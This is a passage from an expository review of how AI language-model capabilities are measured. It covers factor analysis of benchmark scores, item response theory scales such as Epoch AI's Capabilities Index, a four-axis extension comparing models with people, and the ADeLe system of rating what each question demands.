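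Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance both among 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and among 88 models on GLUE, an older set of language tests. On the leaderboard data, parallel analysis suggested two factors, but Ilić rejected the second because it was mainly about one test, TruthfulQA, and because the two factors correlated at 0.8. That is reasonable, but in the invented example mathematics and image reading correlate almost as strongly, even though they differ by design. The leaderboard tests were also narrow, since 19 of the 22 were subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

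In a 2024 follow-up, Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models and analyzed the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests. They expected to find a general factor above four abilities borrowed from research on human intelligence, but that statistical model failed. Instead, they found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50%. Ilić and Gignac warned that the figure for AI models might be inflated because none of their tests measured spatial ability.

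In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied PCA to the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, more to predict performance than to study the dimensions themselves. The first component, a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

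They then related these components to training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. If $S_m$ is the position of model $m$ on the components, $C_m$ is its training compute and $f$ is its family, their observational scaling law is

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between families, so each family follows its own straight line through capability space, and every doubling of compute moves it the same distance along that line. For the first component, the line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family that Ruan and colleagues could compare fairly. Ordinary scaling laws require researchers to train a series of models, whereas this approach uses models that already exist. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do at agentic tasks.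 The components were useful for this prediction whether or not they correspond to real abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a 2026 successor, uses about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones to estimate how high a score developers can reach with a given compute budget.

### "Claudiness"

By 2025 researchers had harder and more varied benchmarks, including tests of vision and controlling a computer. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published that year, Burnham applied PCA to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component had positive weights on its main benchmarks, so it again looked like general capability, but it accounted for only about half the variance.

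The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis. It had large positive weights on tests of agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on VideoMME, a video test (−0.35), and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). Burnham first described it as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The sign of a PCA component is arbitrary, so if it had been reversed, Burnham might have called the component "GPT-ness".

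Most models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Burnham filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This can strengthen patterns already in the known scores. Still, the component matches what people generally believed about Anthropic's priorities at the time, which makes it more credible than the statistics alone would. The component is also only a small correction, because one number already describes the scores well, as suggested by the close fit of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 39 benchmarks into a single scale.

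### Is the general component shrinking?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined whether the number of dimensions changes as AI improves. Krakauer collected results for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, but 58% of the possible scores were missing. The main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science). It calls the first component G. Krakauer also compared seven models from each of two periods on the same five benchmarks:

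| | March 2023 to March 2024 | April to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 59% | 80% |
| First component's share of variance | 92% | 77% |
| Effective dimensionality | 1.19 | 1.62 |

Effective dimensionality turns the full set of eigenvalues into one number:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_k \rho_k^2}$$

where $\rho_k$ is the share of variance that component $k$ accounts for. With five tests, it is 1 if a single component accounts for everything and 5 if all the components have equal shares. For the 19 models together, the shares are 90.0%, 6.6%, 1.9%, 0.9% and 0.6%, which gives

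$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{0.900^2 + 0.066^2 + 0.019^2 + 0.009^2 + 0.006^2} \approx 1.23$$

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all trained larger models on more data, then began to specialise, for example in coding or long chains of reasoning. On this view, AI is spreading into more dimensions as it improves rather than converging on one general ability.

The figures give only weak support for this. Parallel analysis did not retain a second factor in either period, or for the 19 models together. A rise in effective dimensionality also doesn't require a second ability. Suppose five tests all measure the same ability and each pair correlates at $r$. The first component's share is then $(1 + 4r)/5$, and the other four components split the rest equally. If $r$ is 0.90, the share is 92% and the effective dimensionality is 1.18. If $r$ falls to 0.71, they become 77% and 1.66. These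 are almost exactly Krakauer's figures for the two periods.

Saturation could weaken correlations in just this way. As the real differences between models shrink near the maximum score, random error makes up more of what is left. If the real differences have standard deviation $s$ and the errors have standard deviation $\epsilon$, two tests of the same ability correlate at

$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \epsilon^2}$$

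On a test of 200 questions, chance alone produces an error of about 3 points. With that error, $r$ is 0.90 when $s$ is 9 points and 0.71 when $s$ is 4.7 points. If the real differences roughly halved while the mean score rose from 59% to 80%, that alone would explain the change in $r$. Krakauer recognises that saturated benchmarks are useless for factor analysis, but the comparison between the two periods doesn't correct for saturation.

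Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the first component from the scores of the 19 models and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. If five tests are equally correlated, removing their shared component always leaves correlations of −0.25, for the same reason that five numbers add up to zero once you subtract their average from each. The negative correlations therefore don't by themselves show the trade-offs between skills that Krakauer infers from them. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests a division between difficult reasoning and routine execution. However, when Krakauer analysed the two periods separately, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond dropped from 0.92 to 0.13, so confirming the division would take more than seven models per period.

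The comparison also stops in September 2024, about when OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first models to reason at length before answering. Even on a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer had complete results for only four later models, too few for a parallel analysis. It is therefore still unknown whether models from 2026 are more or less specialised than their predecessors.

### Separating size from ability

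Larger models tend to do better on almost every test, so a general factor might be little more than a measure of size. Kearns tested this idea with a structured capabilities model, which adds size to ordinary factor analysis. If model $j$ has $n_j$ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), its abilities are

$$\mathbf{f}_j = \mathbf{w}\,\log n_j + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_j$$

The list $\mathbf{w}$ specifies how much each ability rises with size, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_j$ is the part that size doesn't explain. The statistical model also allows for scores that rise along an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line, and for guessing, since even a very weak AI model gets about 25% on four-option questions.

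Kearns used results for 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems. When the analysis included model size, the dominant factor disappeared, and the factor model did better on fit indices that reward simplicity. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis more accurately than observational scaling laws did, which is good evidence that it separates the abilities more usefully.

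The general factor reflects more than model size. Ilić found a correlation of 0.48 between parameter count and the general factor, so size explained only 23% of the variance in that factor. One likely reason is that parameter count doesn't capture the amount or quality of a model's training data. Two models with 7 billion parameters can differ greatly in general ability if one is two years newer. Kearns acknowledges that the structured capabilities model cannot establish cause and effect.

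Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, include both size and the amount of training data, and also allow for differences between families. For model $i$ in family $f$, the list of abilities is

$$\boldsymbol{\theta}_i = \boldsymbol{\alpha}_f + \beta^{\top}\mathbf{x}_i$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ contains the logarithms of the model's size and training data and the product of the two. Each family has its own starting point $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_f$, but $\beta$ is the same for all. In capability space, two families that begin with the same size and data and grow by the same amount therefore move in the same direction and by the same distance. Ruan and colleagues allowed each family its own direction, and Cai and colleagues argue that estimating so many separate slopes led to a poor fit and weak predictions.

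The researchers chose the number of dimensions using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a statistical model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra number it estimates. With 285 language models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks, the criterion improved sharply from one dimension to three and levelled off after four, so they used four. They then chose a meaning for each dimension by tying it to one benchmark: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense and BIG-Bench Hard for logic and language.

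The number of dimensions is less certain than it looks. The 12 benchmarks come from two versions of the leaderboard, with 168 models in the first and 215 in the second, so only 98 of the 285 models were tested on both sets. The estimated relationship between a test from the old set, such as HellaSwag, and one from the new set, such as MATH, depends heavily on those 98. Where the curve levels off is also a matter of judgement, and Cai and colleagues report results for six dimensions as well.

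### Why the counts differ

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić, 2023 leaderboard data | 1,232 | 22 | One factor: 85% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
| Epoch AI, "Claudiness" | Models with 8 or more scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | First component about 50%, second borderline |
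| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | First component 90% |
| Cai and colleagues | 285 | 12 | Four dimensions |

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same pattern. Burnell and colleagues' three factors have correlations of 0.22 to 0.51, so another researcher could have placed a general factor above them. The percentages are also not directly comparable, because some come from PCA and others from factor analysis. For the same invented table, PCA gave 80% and factor analysis gave 67%.

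The choice of models matters because a wide range of ability makes any general factor look stronger. Ilić's first sample included models from 1 million to 180 billion parameters, and almost any test would rank the largest of those above the smallest. Five leading models differ much less in overall ability, so their specialisms matter more to someone choosing between them. A sample with many versions of the same base model has a different problem, since it counts that model's particular strengths and weaknesses many times.

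An analysis can only find dimensions that its tests measure. If we removed the image tests from the invented example, the analysis would no longer separate mathematics from image reading, though the models would still differ in both. "Claudiness" could not have appeared in Ilić's data, which had no tests of agents or vision. Burnell and colleagues make a similar point about HELM, whose tasks were supposed to cover many abilities but may measure only three.

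Growth over time can also create a general component without any shared ability. In the invented example, scores on the general component differ between the two years but are the same for all models within a year. If we analyse only the second year, the correlation between the two mathematics tests falls from 0.856 to 0.28, and the correlation between mathematics and image tests falls from 0.672 to −0.64. The general component then accounts for none of the variance, and the contrast between mathematics and images accounts for 64%.

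Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose with release date, subtracted that trend, and repeated the PCA on the 19 models. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Shared growth therefore inflates the general component but does not seem to be its only source. Models released at the same time can still differ in size and in how much their developers spent on them, which would also produce a general component.

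### A factor describes a group of models

A factor summarises how a group of models differ from one another, so a single model studied alone has no factors. Factor analysis therefore cannot show that the general factor is something inside each model that limits everything the model does. In the invented example, the general component disappeared when we dropped the older models, although nothing inside the newer ones had changed.

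Psychologists have argued since Spearman's time about whether a single general ability explains why test scores correlate. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that scores would correlate even without a general ability if each test drew on many small skills and the tests shared some of them. Krakauer distinguishes the correlation, which nearly everyone accepts, from the disputed claim that one mental capacity causes it. Overlapping training data could have the same effect on language models' scores as Thomson's overlapping skills.

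Burnham describes the dispute using two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so improving it improves every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and scores rise together because customers want many skills and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores look about the same in both. Burnham takes "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries also suggests a contingent world, though they might do this even if skills transferred well between industries.

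If the general component reflects one ability, progress on today's benchmarks should carry over to tasks that nobody has trained models for. If it reflects developers' effort across many areas, each new task will need its own data and investment, and progress could become much more uneven if that investment slowed. Burnham suggests testing this by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models have not been trained on follow the general component. This is difficult because outsiders rarely know what a model's training data included.

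Both methods also use only differences between models, so a task that every model fails contributes nothing to any component or factor. This matters for any comparison with people, because the count would miss an ability that all people have and all models lack, however important it was.

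## Joining benchmarks on one scale or several

Counting dimensions requires a table of scores for the same models on the same tests, and such tables rarely cover more than a year or two. Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Developers then move to harder ones, so models from different years often have no test in common. In Epoch AI's records for three mathematics tests, Meta's LLaMA-65B, from February 2023, has a score only on GSM8K, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has scores only on the two harder tests. Plotting a trajectory from one model to the other requires putting the tests on a common scale.

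### How item response theory links tests

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had taken different exams. It puts each student's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale, and predicts the chance of a correct answer from the gap between them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this to AI by treating models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. Their predicted score for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

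$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\left(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Elo ratings use the same S-shaped curve, with an opponent in place of the benchmark.

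Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a pair of examples on the scale it now uses. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and the ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. GPT-5 has a capability of 150, so its predicted scores are

$$\sigma(0.08 \times 4.6) = 59\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma(0.21 \times 4.6) = 72\%$$

The same calculation for a weaker and a stronger model gives this table:

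| Capability | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates the first two models much better than WeirdML does, but the third already scores so close to the maximum that ARC-AGI can hardly measure better models. Scores near the maximum also give less precise estimates of capability. On ARC-AGI, an error of 3 percentage points changes the estimated capability by 0.6 points if the model scores about 50%, and by 3 points if it scores about 95%. Epoch AI assumes that errors get smaller near 0% and 100%, which reduces the change at 95% to 1.3 points, still more than double the change at 50%.

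Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two. In Epoch AI's records, such models link GSM8K to OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for a school competition), and OTIS Mock AIME to FrontierMath. "High" means the model was set to reason at length.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 54% | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | |
| o3-mini (high) | | 77% | 11% |
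| GPT-5 (high) | | 91% | 27% |

Suppose that all three tests have a slope of 0.2. Inverting the formula places a model with a score of $p$ at $\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)/0.2$ points above the test's difficulty. GPT-4o mini is then 11.6 points above GSM8K and 12.9 points below OTIS Mock AIME, so OTIS Mock AIME is 24.5 points harder than GSM8K. Similarly, o3-mini's scores make FrontierMath 16.5 points harder than OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5 is 5.0 points below FrontierMath, and LLaMA-65B is 0.8 points above GSM8K. GPT-5 is therefore 24.5 + 16.5 − 5.0 − 0.8, or about 35 points, above LLaMA-65B, although the two models were never given the same test.

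GPT-5's score on OTIS Mock AIME gives almost exactly the same answer, which is a check on the chain. In Epoch AI's early version of the index, which estimated each slope and used every available score at once, the distance was 38.

The chain determines only relative positions, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's continually updated version, the ECI, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are at 1.81 and 2.65 on the first scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points. GPT-4's score of 1.60 on the first scale converts to 125, close to the 126 in Epoch AI's figures from 2026.

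### What a single scale recovers

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three scores or fewer because such models connect the benchmarks poorly. The formula uses neither release dates nor training compute, yet its capability estimates for leading models rose roughly in a straight line over time. The ranking also matched most users' experience, with GPT-5 first, followed by o3 and Grok 4.

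Ho and colleagues then compared the scale with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The scale's capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks removes some of their individual noise, though the time-horizon tasks mainly involve software.

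They also checked whether developers' attention to particular tests had distorted the results. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report than on others, which is less than three months of progress at the rate in the paper. Random splits of the benchmarks would produce differences of similar size. But each group had so few tests that the check could have missed a moderate bias.

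The distances between scores on the ECI are less certain than the ranking. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this depends on the curve assumed to relate capability to benchmark scores, and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the Rosetta data equally well. The objection that capability has no natural unit therefore still stands. Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting distances by comparison with familiar models instead. For example, o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

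Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks rather than single questions because many test-makers don't publish results for each question. But if someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would give it double weight, as happened with the near-identical coding tests in the earlier example. The estimated difficulty of the newest tests is also probably too high, because most models score near zero on them and there is little data on where the curve begins to rise.

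The current ECI covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting the curve, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and the highest attainable score counts as 100%. On a four-option test, 70% becomes 60%. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the main tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, so the highest attainable score would be 57%, and GPT-5's 27% would become 47%. In the chain above, this raises GPT-5 by only about one point, because the rescaling also lowers the estimated difficulty of FrontierMath.

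Epoch AI publishes a 90% range with each value. In its summer 2026 figures, Claude Fable 5 is at 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). Overlapping ranges don't settle which model is better, because some of the uncertainty is about the scale itself and shifts both models together. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) replaced the single best fit with a range of plausible ones, which allows direct comparisons between models. Each refit uses all the data, so a model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. The scale has no maximum. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that the record in November 2026 was 174, held by Claude Fable 5.2.

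### What one number misses

A residual is the difference between a model's actual score and the score the formula predicts. If one number fully described each model, the residuals would be random noise. Ho and colleagues found patterns in the residuals on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

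Later data support the part about code. For its domain-specific indexes, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general ECI and re-estimates each model's capability from one subject's tests. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude scored above their general ECI in software and below it in mathematics, though the mathematics gap was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A residual can therefore reflect a developer's priorities at a particular time rather than a permanent feature of its models.

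Two models can also have similar totals for different reasons. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a general ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 one of 164, but in software Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. On a test of about that difficulty, those three points correspond to a score difference of 6 percentage points if the test has WeirdML's slope and 16 if it has ARC-AGI's. The published totals can also change. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166, still behind Astra.

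The domain indexes cannot show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics or in software. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If scores on mathematics tests suddenly began to rise twice as fast, this could appear in the general fit as steeper slopes on those tests rather than larger gains in capability. The indexes can still show a one-off jump, or a model family that moves from below its general level to above it.

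### Giving each model several abilities

The multidimensional version of IRT replaces the single capability with several abilities:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(\sum_k a_k\theta_k - d\right)$$

A model's ability on axis $k$ is $\theta_k$. A benchmark's loading $a_k$ measures how much that ability counts, and $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty. In an invented example with two axes, mathematics and coding, model J has abilities (2, 0), model K has (0, 2) and model L has (1, 1). The mathematics test has loadings (1, 0.2) and the coding test has (0.2, 1), both with a difficulty of 1. A mixed test has loadings (0.6, 0.6) and a difficulty of 0.6.

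| Model | Mathematics test | Coding test | Mixed test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 73% | 35% | 65% | 58% |
| K | 35% | 73% | 65% | 58% |
| L | 55% | 55% | 65% | 58% |

J's score on the mathematics test, for example, is $\sigma(1 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 0 - 1) = \sigma(1)$, or 73%. A single scale would give all three models about the same capability and predict about 54% for each on the mathematics test. This prediction is almost right for L, 19 points too low for J and 19 points too high for K. Someone choosing a coding model would want K, but the single scale gives no reason to prefer it.

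The formula is called compensatory because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. J does as well as L on the mixed test even though J's coding ability is no higher than zero. This assumption may be wrong for a task that needs both skills, such as writing a program to test a mathematical conjecture. An alternative formula multiplies together a separate curve for each ability, so that one weakness lowers the whole score, but it is harder to fit.

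The choice of axes also needs extra assumptions. In the example, we could instead describe each model by its average ability $s$ and by $t$, half the difference between its mathematics and coding abilities. The mathematics test would then have loadings (1.2, 0.8), the coding test would have (1.2, −0.8), and every predicted score would be the same. Requiring all loadings to be positive rules out this second description, but only by convention, because both descriptions fit the scores equally well. The rule would also exclude an axis like "Claudiness", which has positive weights on some tests and negative weights on others.

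### Four axes with people on the map

In September 2026, researchers published an extension of the ECI with four axes, partly to put people on the same map as AI models. Skilled generalists score 98% on ARC-AGI but only 22% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single scale cannot reproduce this, because it puts any two test-takers in the same order on every test.

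The researchers added nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. The table was only 6% full, with about six scores for each test-taker, and at first repeated runs of the fit settled on two different sets of axes. They then added two assumptions. The first is that experts must be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members. The second is that each new model in a family probably improves on the previous one, more so after a longer gap, but the data can override this. All ten runs agreed on the axes only with both assumptions. The researchers named each axis after the tests that depend most purely on it.

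| Axis | Defining tests | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and 2, and VPCT (predicting simple physical events from pictures) | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | WMDP and GPQA (expert science questions), FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro (long practical tasks) | About level with skilled generalists |
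| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, AI2's ARC, BoolQ (older question-answering tests) | Below people |

The second row is the best supported. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 94.6%, compared with 81.2% for experts in the relevant field. But the researchers think the axis has more to do with recalling facts across a whole field than with doing science. On WMDP's chemistry questions, people with doctorates in chemistry scored 43.3%.

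The experts' lead in Fluid Intelligence is much less certain. None of the expert groups had a score on ARC-AGI or VPCT, so their position depends largely on the rule that experts are at least as good as generalists. Four of the ten runs fit the scores equally well but placed the human groups differently, with the best models below average people on this axis. The comparison is also out of date, since ARC Prize now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, where the average person scored 60%.

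The Legacy QA axis may reflect when people stopped using certain tests rather than an ability those tests share. No leading model has taken the tests that define it, and most scores on those tests come from models released by mid-2024. The researchers therefore left the axis out of their forecasts.

### One axis or four

The researchers compared versions by hiding individual scores and calculating the probability each version assigned to the true values. The log probability was about 1,000 higher with four axes than with one (standard error 33), and about 190 higher than with three (standard error 14), so most of the improvement came from the second and third axes. The gain over a single axis is too large to be due to chance. Some of it comes from including people, whose strengths differ from those of AI models much more than the models' strengths differ from one another.

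Each extra axis also requires more data. With four axes, six scores have to determine four numbers for each test-taker instead of one, and each benchmark needs four loadings instead of one slope, in addition to its difficulty. That is why the four-axis version needed assumptions about experts and model families, while the ECI can rank AI models without them. Epoch AI says it uses a single factor because benchmarks are highly correlated. One axis is a reasonable choice for comparing AI models over several years, especially if readers can also see the residuals, but it is not enough for comparing models with people.

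Collecting more data would help more than adding a fifth axis. Running OpenBookQA on a current model would show whether people really lead on Legacy QA, and giving ARC-AGI puzzles to the experts who took GPQA would test whether they should be placed above the generalists.

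## Profiles built from lists of human abilities

The four axes in the extended ECI were derived from scores and named afterwards. Other researchers first choose a list of abilities, from psychology or expert judgement, and then rate each system on each ability. The main advantage is that axes defined in advance stay the same, and testing a new model doesn't change the positions of earlier models. Factors inferred from scores can change whenever the set of models or tests changes. However, it is difficult to show that abilities chosen with people in mind also describe machines.

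### Rating what each question demands

The most developed system of this kind is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated questions on 18 scales by what someone needs to answer them. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and mind modelling (working out what other people believe and want). Five cover knowledge: the natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and everyday life. The other two, volume and atypicality, don't measure abilities. Volume is how long a competent person would need, and atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have already appeared in a textbook or online, where a model could have memorised it. Each question also has an unguessability score, the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75%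 for a question with four options.

Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 to 5+. On the science scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. On the spatial reasoning scale, copying text from one document to another is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5.

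To make level 4 on one scale comparable with level 4 on another, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb about how rare it is to find someone who can answer. A question belongs at level $l$ if a random group of $10^l$ people has a 95% chance of including at least one who gets it right. If a fraction $p$ of people can answer it, then

$$1 - (1-p)^{10^l} = 0.95, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{10^l}$$

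The levels imply that about 3 people in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3, and 3 in 100,000 at level 5. These fractions seem too small, even allowing for how much people forget, because level 3 questions are at high-school level and level 5 questions are at graduate level. Other researchers have since tried to calibrate the levels against the world's population, but their extrapolations are still fragile. The levels are therefore better understood as descriptions of difficulty than as measured frequencies.

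OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, producing 289,944 ratings. For each scale, it received a description of every level with three examples, reasoned step by step about the question, and chose a whole number from 0 to 5. Five of the paper's authors also rated 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question, and met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the settled ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement. The five people's agreement with one another before the meeting averaged 0.83. This is good evidence that the descriptions are clear, but weaker evidence that outsiders would choose the same levels, since all five people belonged to the project.

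Question ratings also let researchers check what a benchmark measures. For 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the developers said they were measuring with those that the questions turned out to measure. In nine benchmarks, the two lists had no ability in common. The best match was SciBench, a set of college science problems, where two of the five abilities on either list were on both. An axis named after a benchmark's title may therefore misdescribe what the benchmark measures.

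### Reading an ability level from a curve

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions that are rated no higher on any other scale. For example, one question is rated 5 for applied sciences, 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning and 0 for mind modelling. It counts towards the applied-science result but not the natural-science one, because a model that fails it might lack only the applied-science ability.

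They then calculate the share of correct answers at each level and fit the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, but to one model's results at a time. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 is expected to answer only half of level-4 questions correctly.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, from 3,785 questions at levels 2 to 5. If the curve had a slope of 1, Llama's chance of success at level $l$ would be $\sigma(4.3 - l)$:

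| Level | Questions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 91% |
| 3 | 663 | 79% |
| 4 | 2,366 | 57% |
| 5 | 699 | 33% |

The average over all the questions is then 57%, close to Llama's actual score of 62%. If a test-maker included every level-5 question 500 times, the average would fall to 33%, but the success rate at each level and the ability of 4.3 would stay the same. An ability level therefore depends much less than an average score does on how many hard questions a test contains.

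The levels are least reliable for the strongest models. No question is rated above 5, so Zhou and colleagues assume that every model's success rate falls to zero by an imaginary level 20, and they weight this assumption heavily when fitting the curve. If a model answered every question correctly, its answers would show only that its ability was above 5, and its exact level would come from the assumption. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, already answered 84% of the questions correctly.

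The method can also hide unevenness. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences, and faces a question rated 4 and 3 on those scales. It will probably fail because its natural-science ability is too low. But the failure lowers its formal-science result, and the question doesn't count toward its natural-science result. The model's strongest ability then looks weaker than it is, which makes the profile look more even.

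### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly. For each model, they trained a random forest, a standard predictor that combines many decision trees, on the 18 ratings and the unguessability score. They compared it with a predictor that used the average meaning of a question's words and with a language model trained on the full text of the questions. The figures below show how often a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where random guessing would score 0.5.

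| Predictor | Tasks seen in training | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average word meaning | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings predict no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they predict better on unfamiliar ones. On new benchmarks, their predicted chances of success were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the language model. The results were worse for reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the figure for o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge models like o1, and today's models are stronger than o1.

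These results support the question ratings more directly than the profiles. The random forest learns from a model's earlier answers, not from the model's 18 ability levels. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report that six of the 19 numbers predict almost as well as all of them, losing only about 0.01 to 0.03. Volume, atypicality and unguessability, none of which is an ability, predict fairly well on their own. The ADeLe Team has concluded that the initial choice of abilities matters little if researchers then test which ones predict success. That is a sensible way to build a predictor, but it means that good predictions are not evidence that these 18 scales are the right ones.

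### Following models over time

In August 2026, researchers plotted the ADeLe profiles of 21 models against their release dates. They combined the 18 scales into ten groups and fitted a straight line for each group to the models that had set or equalled a record.

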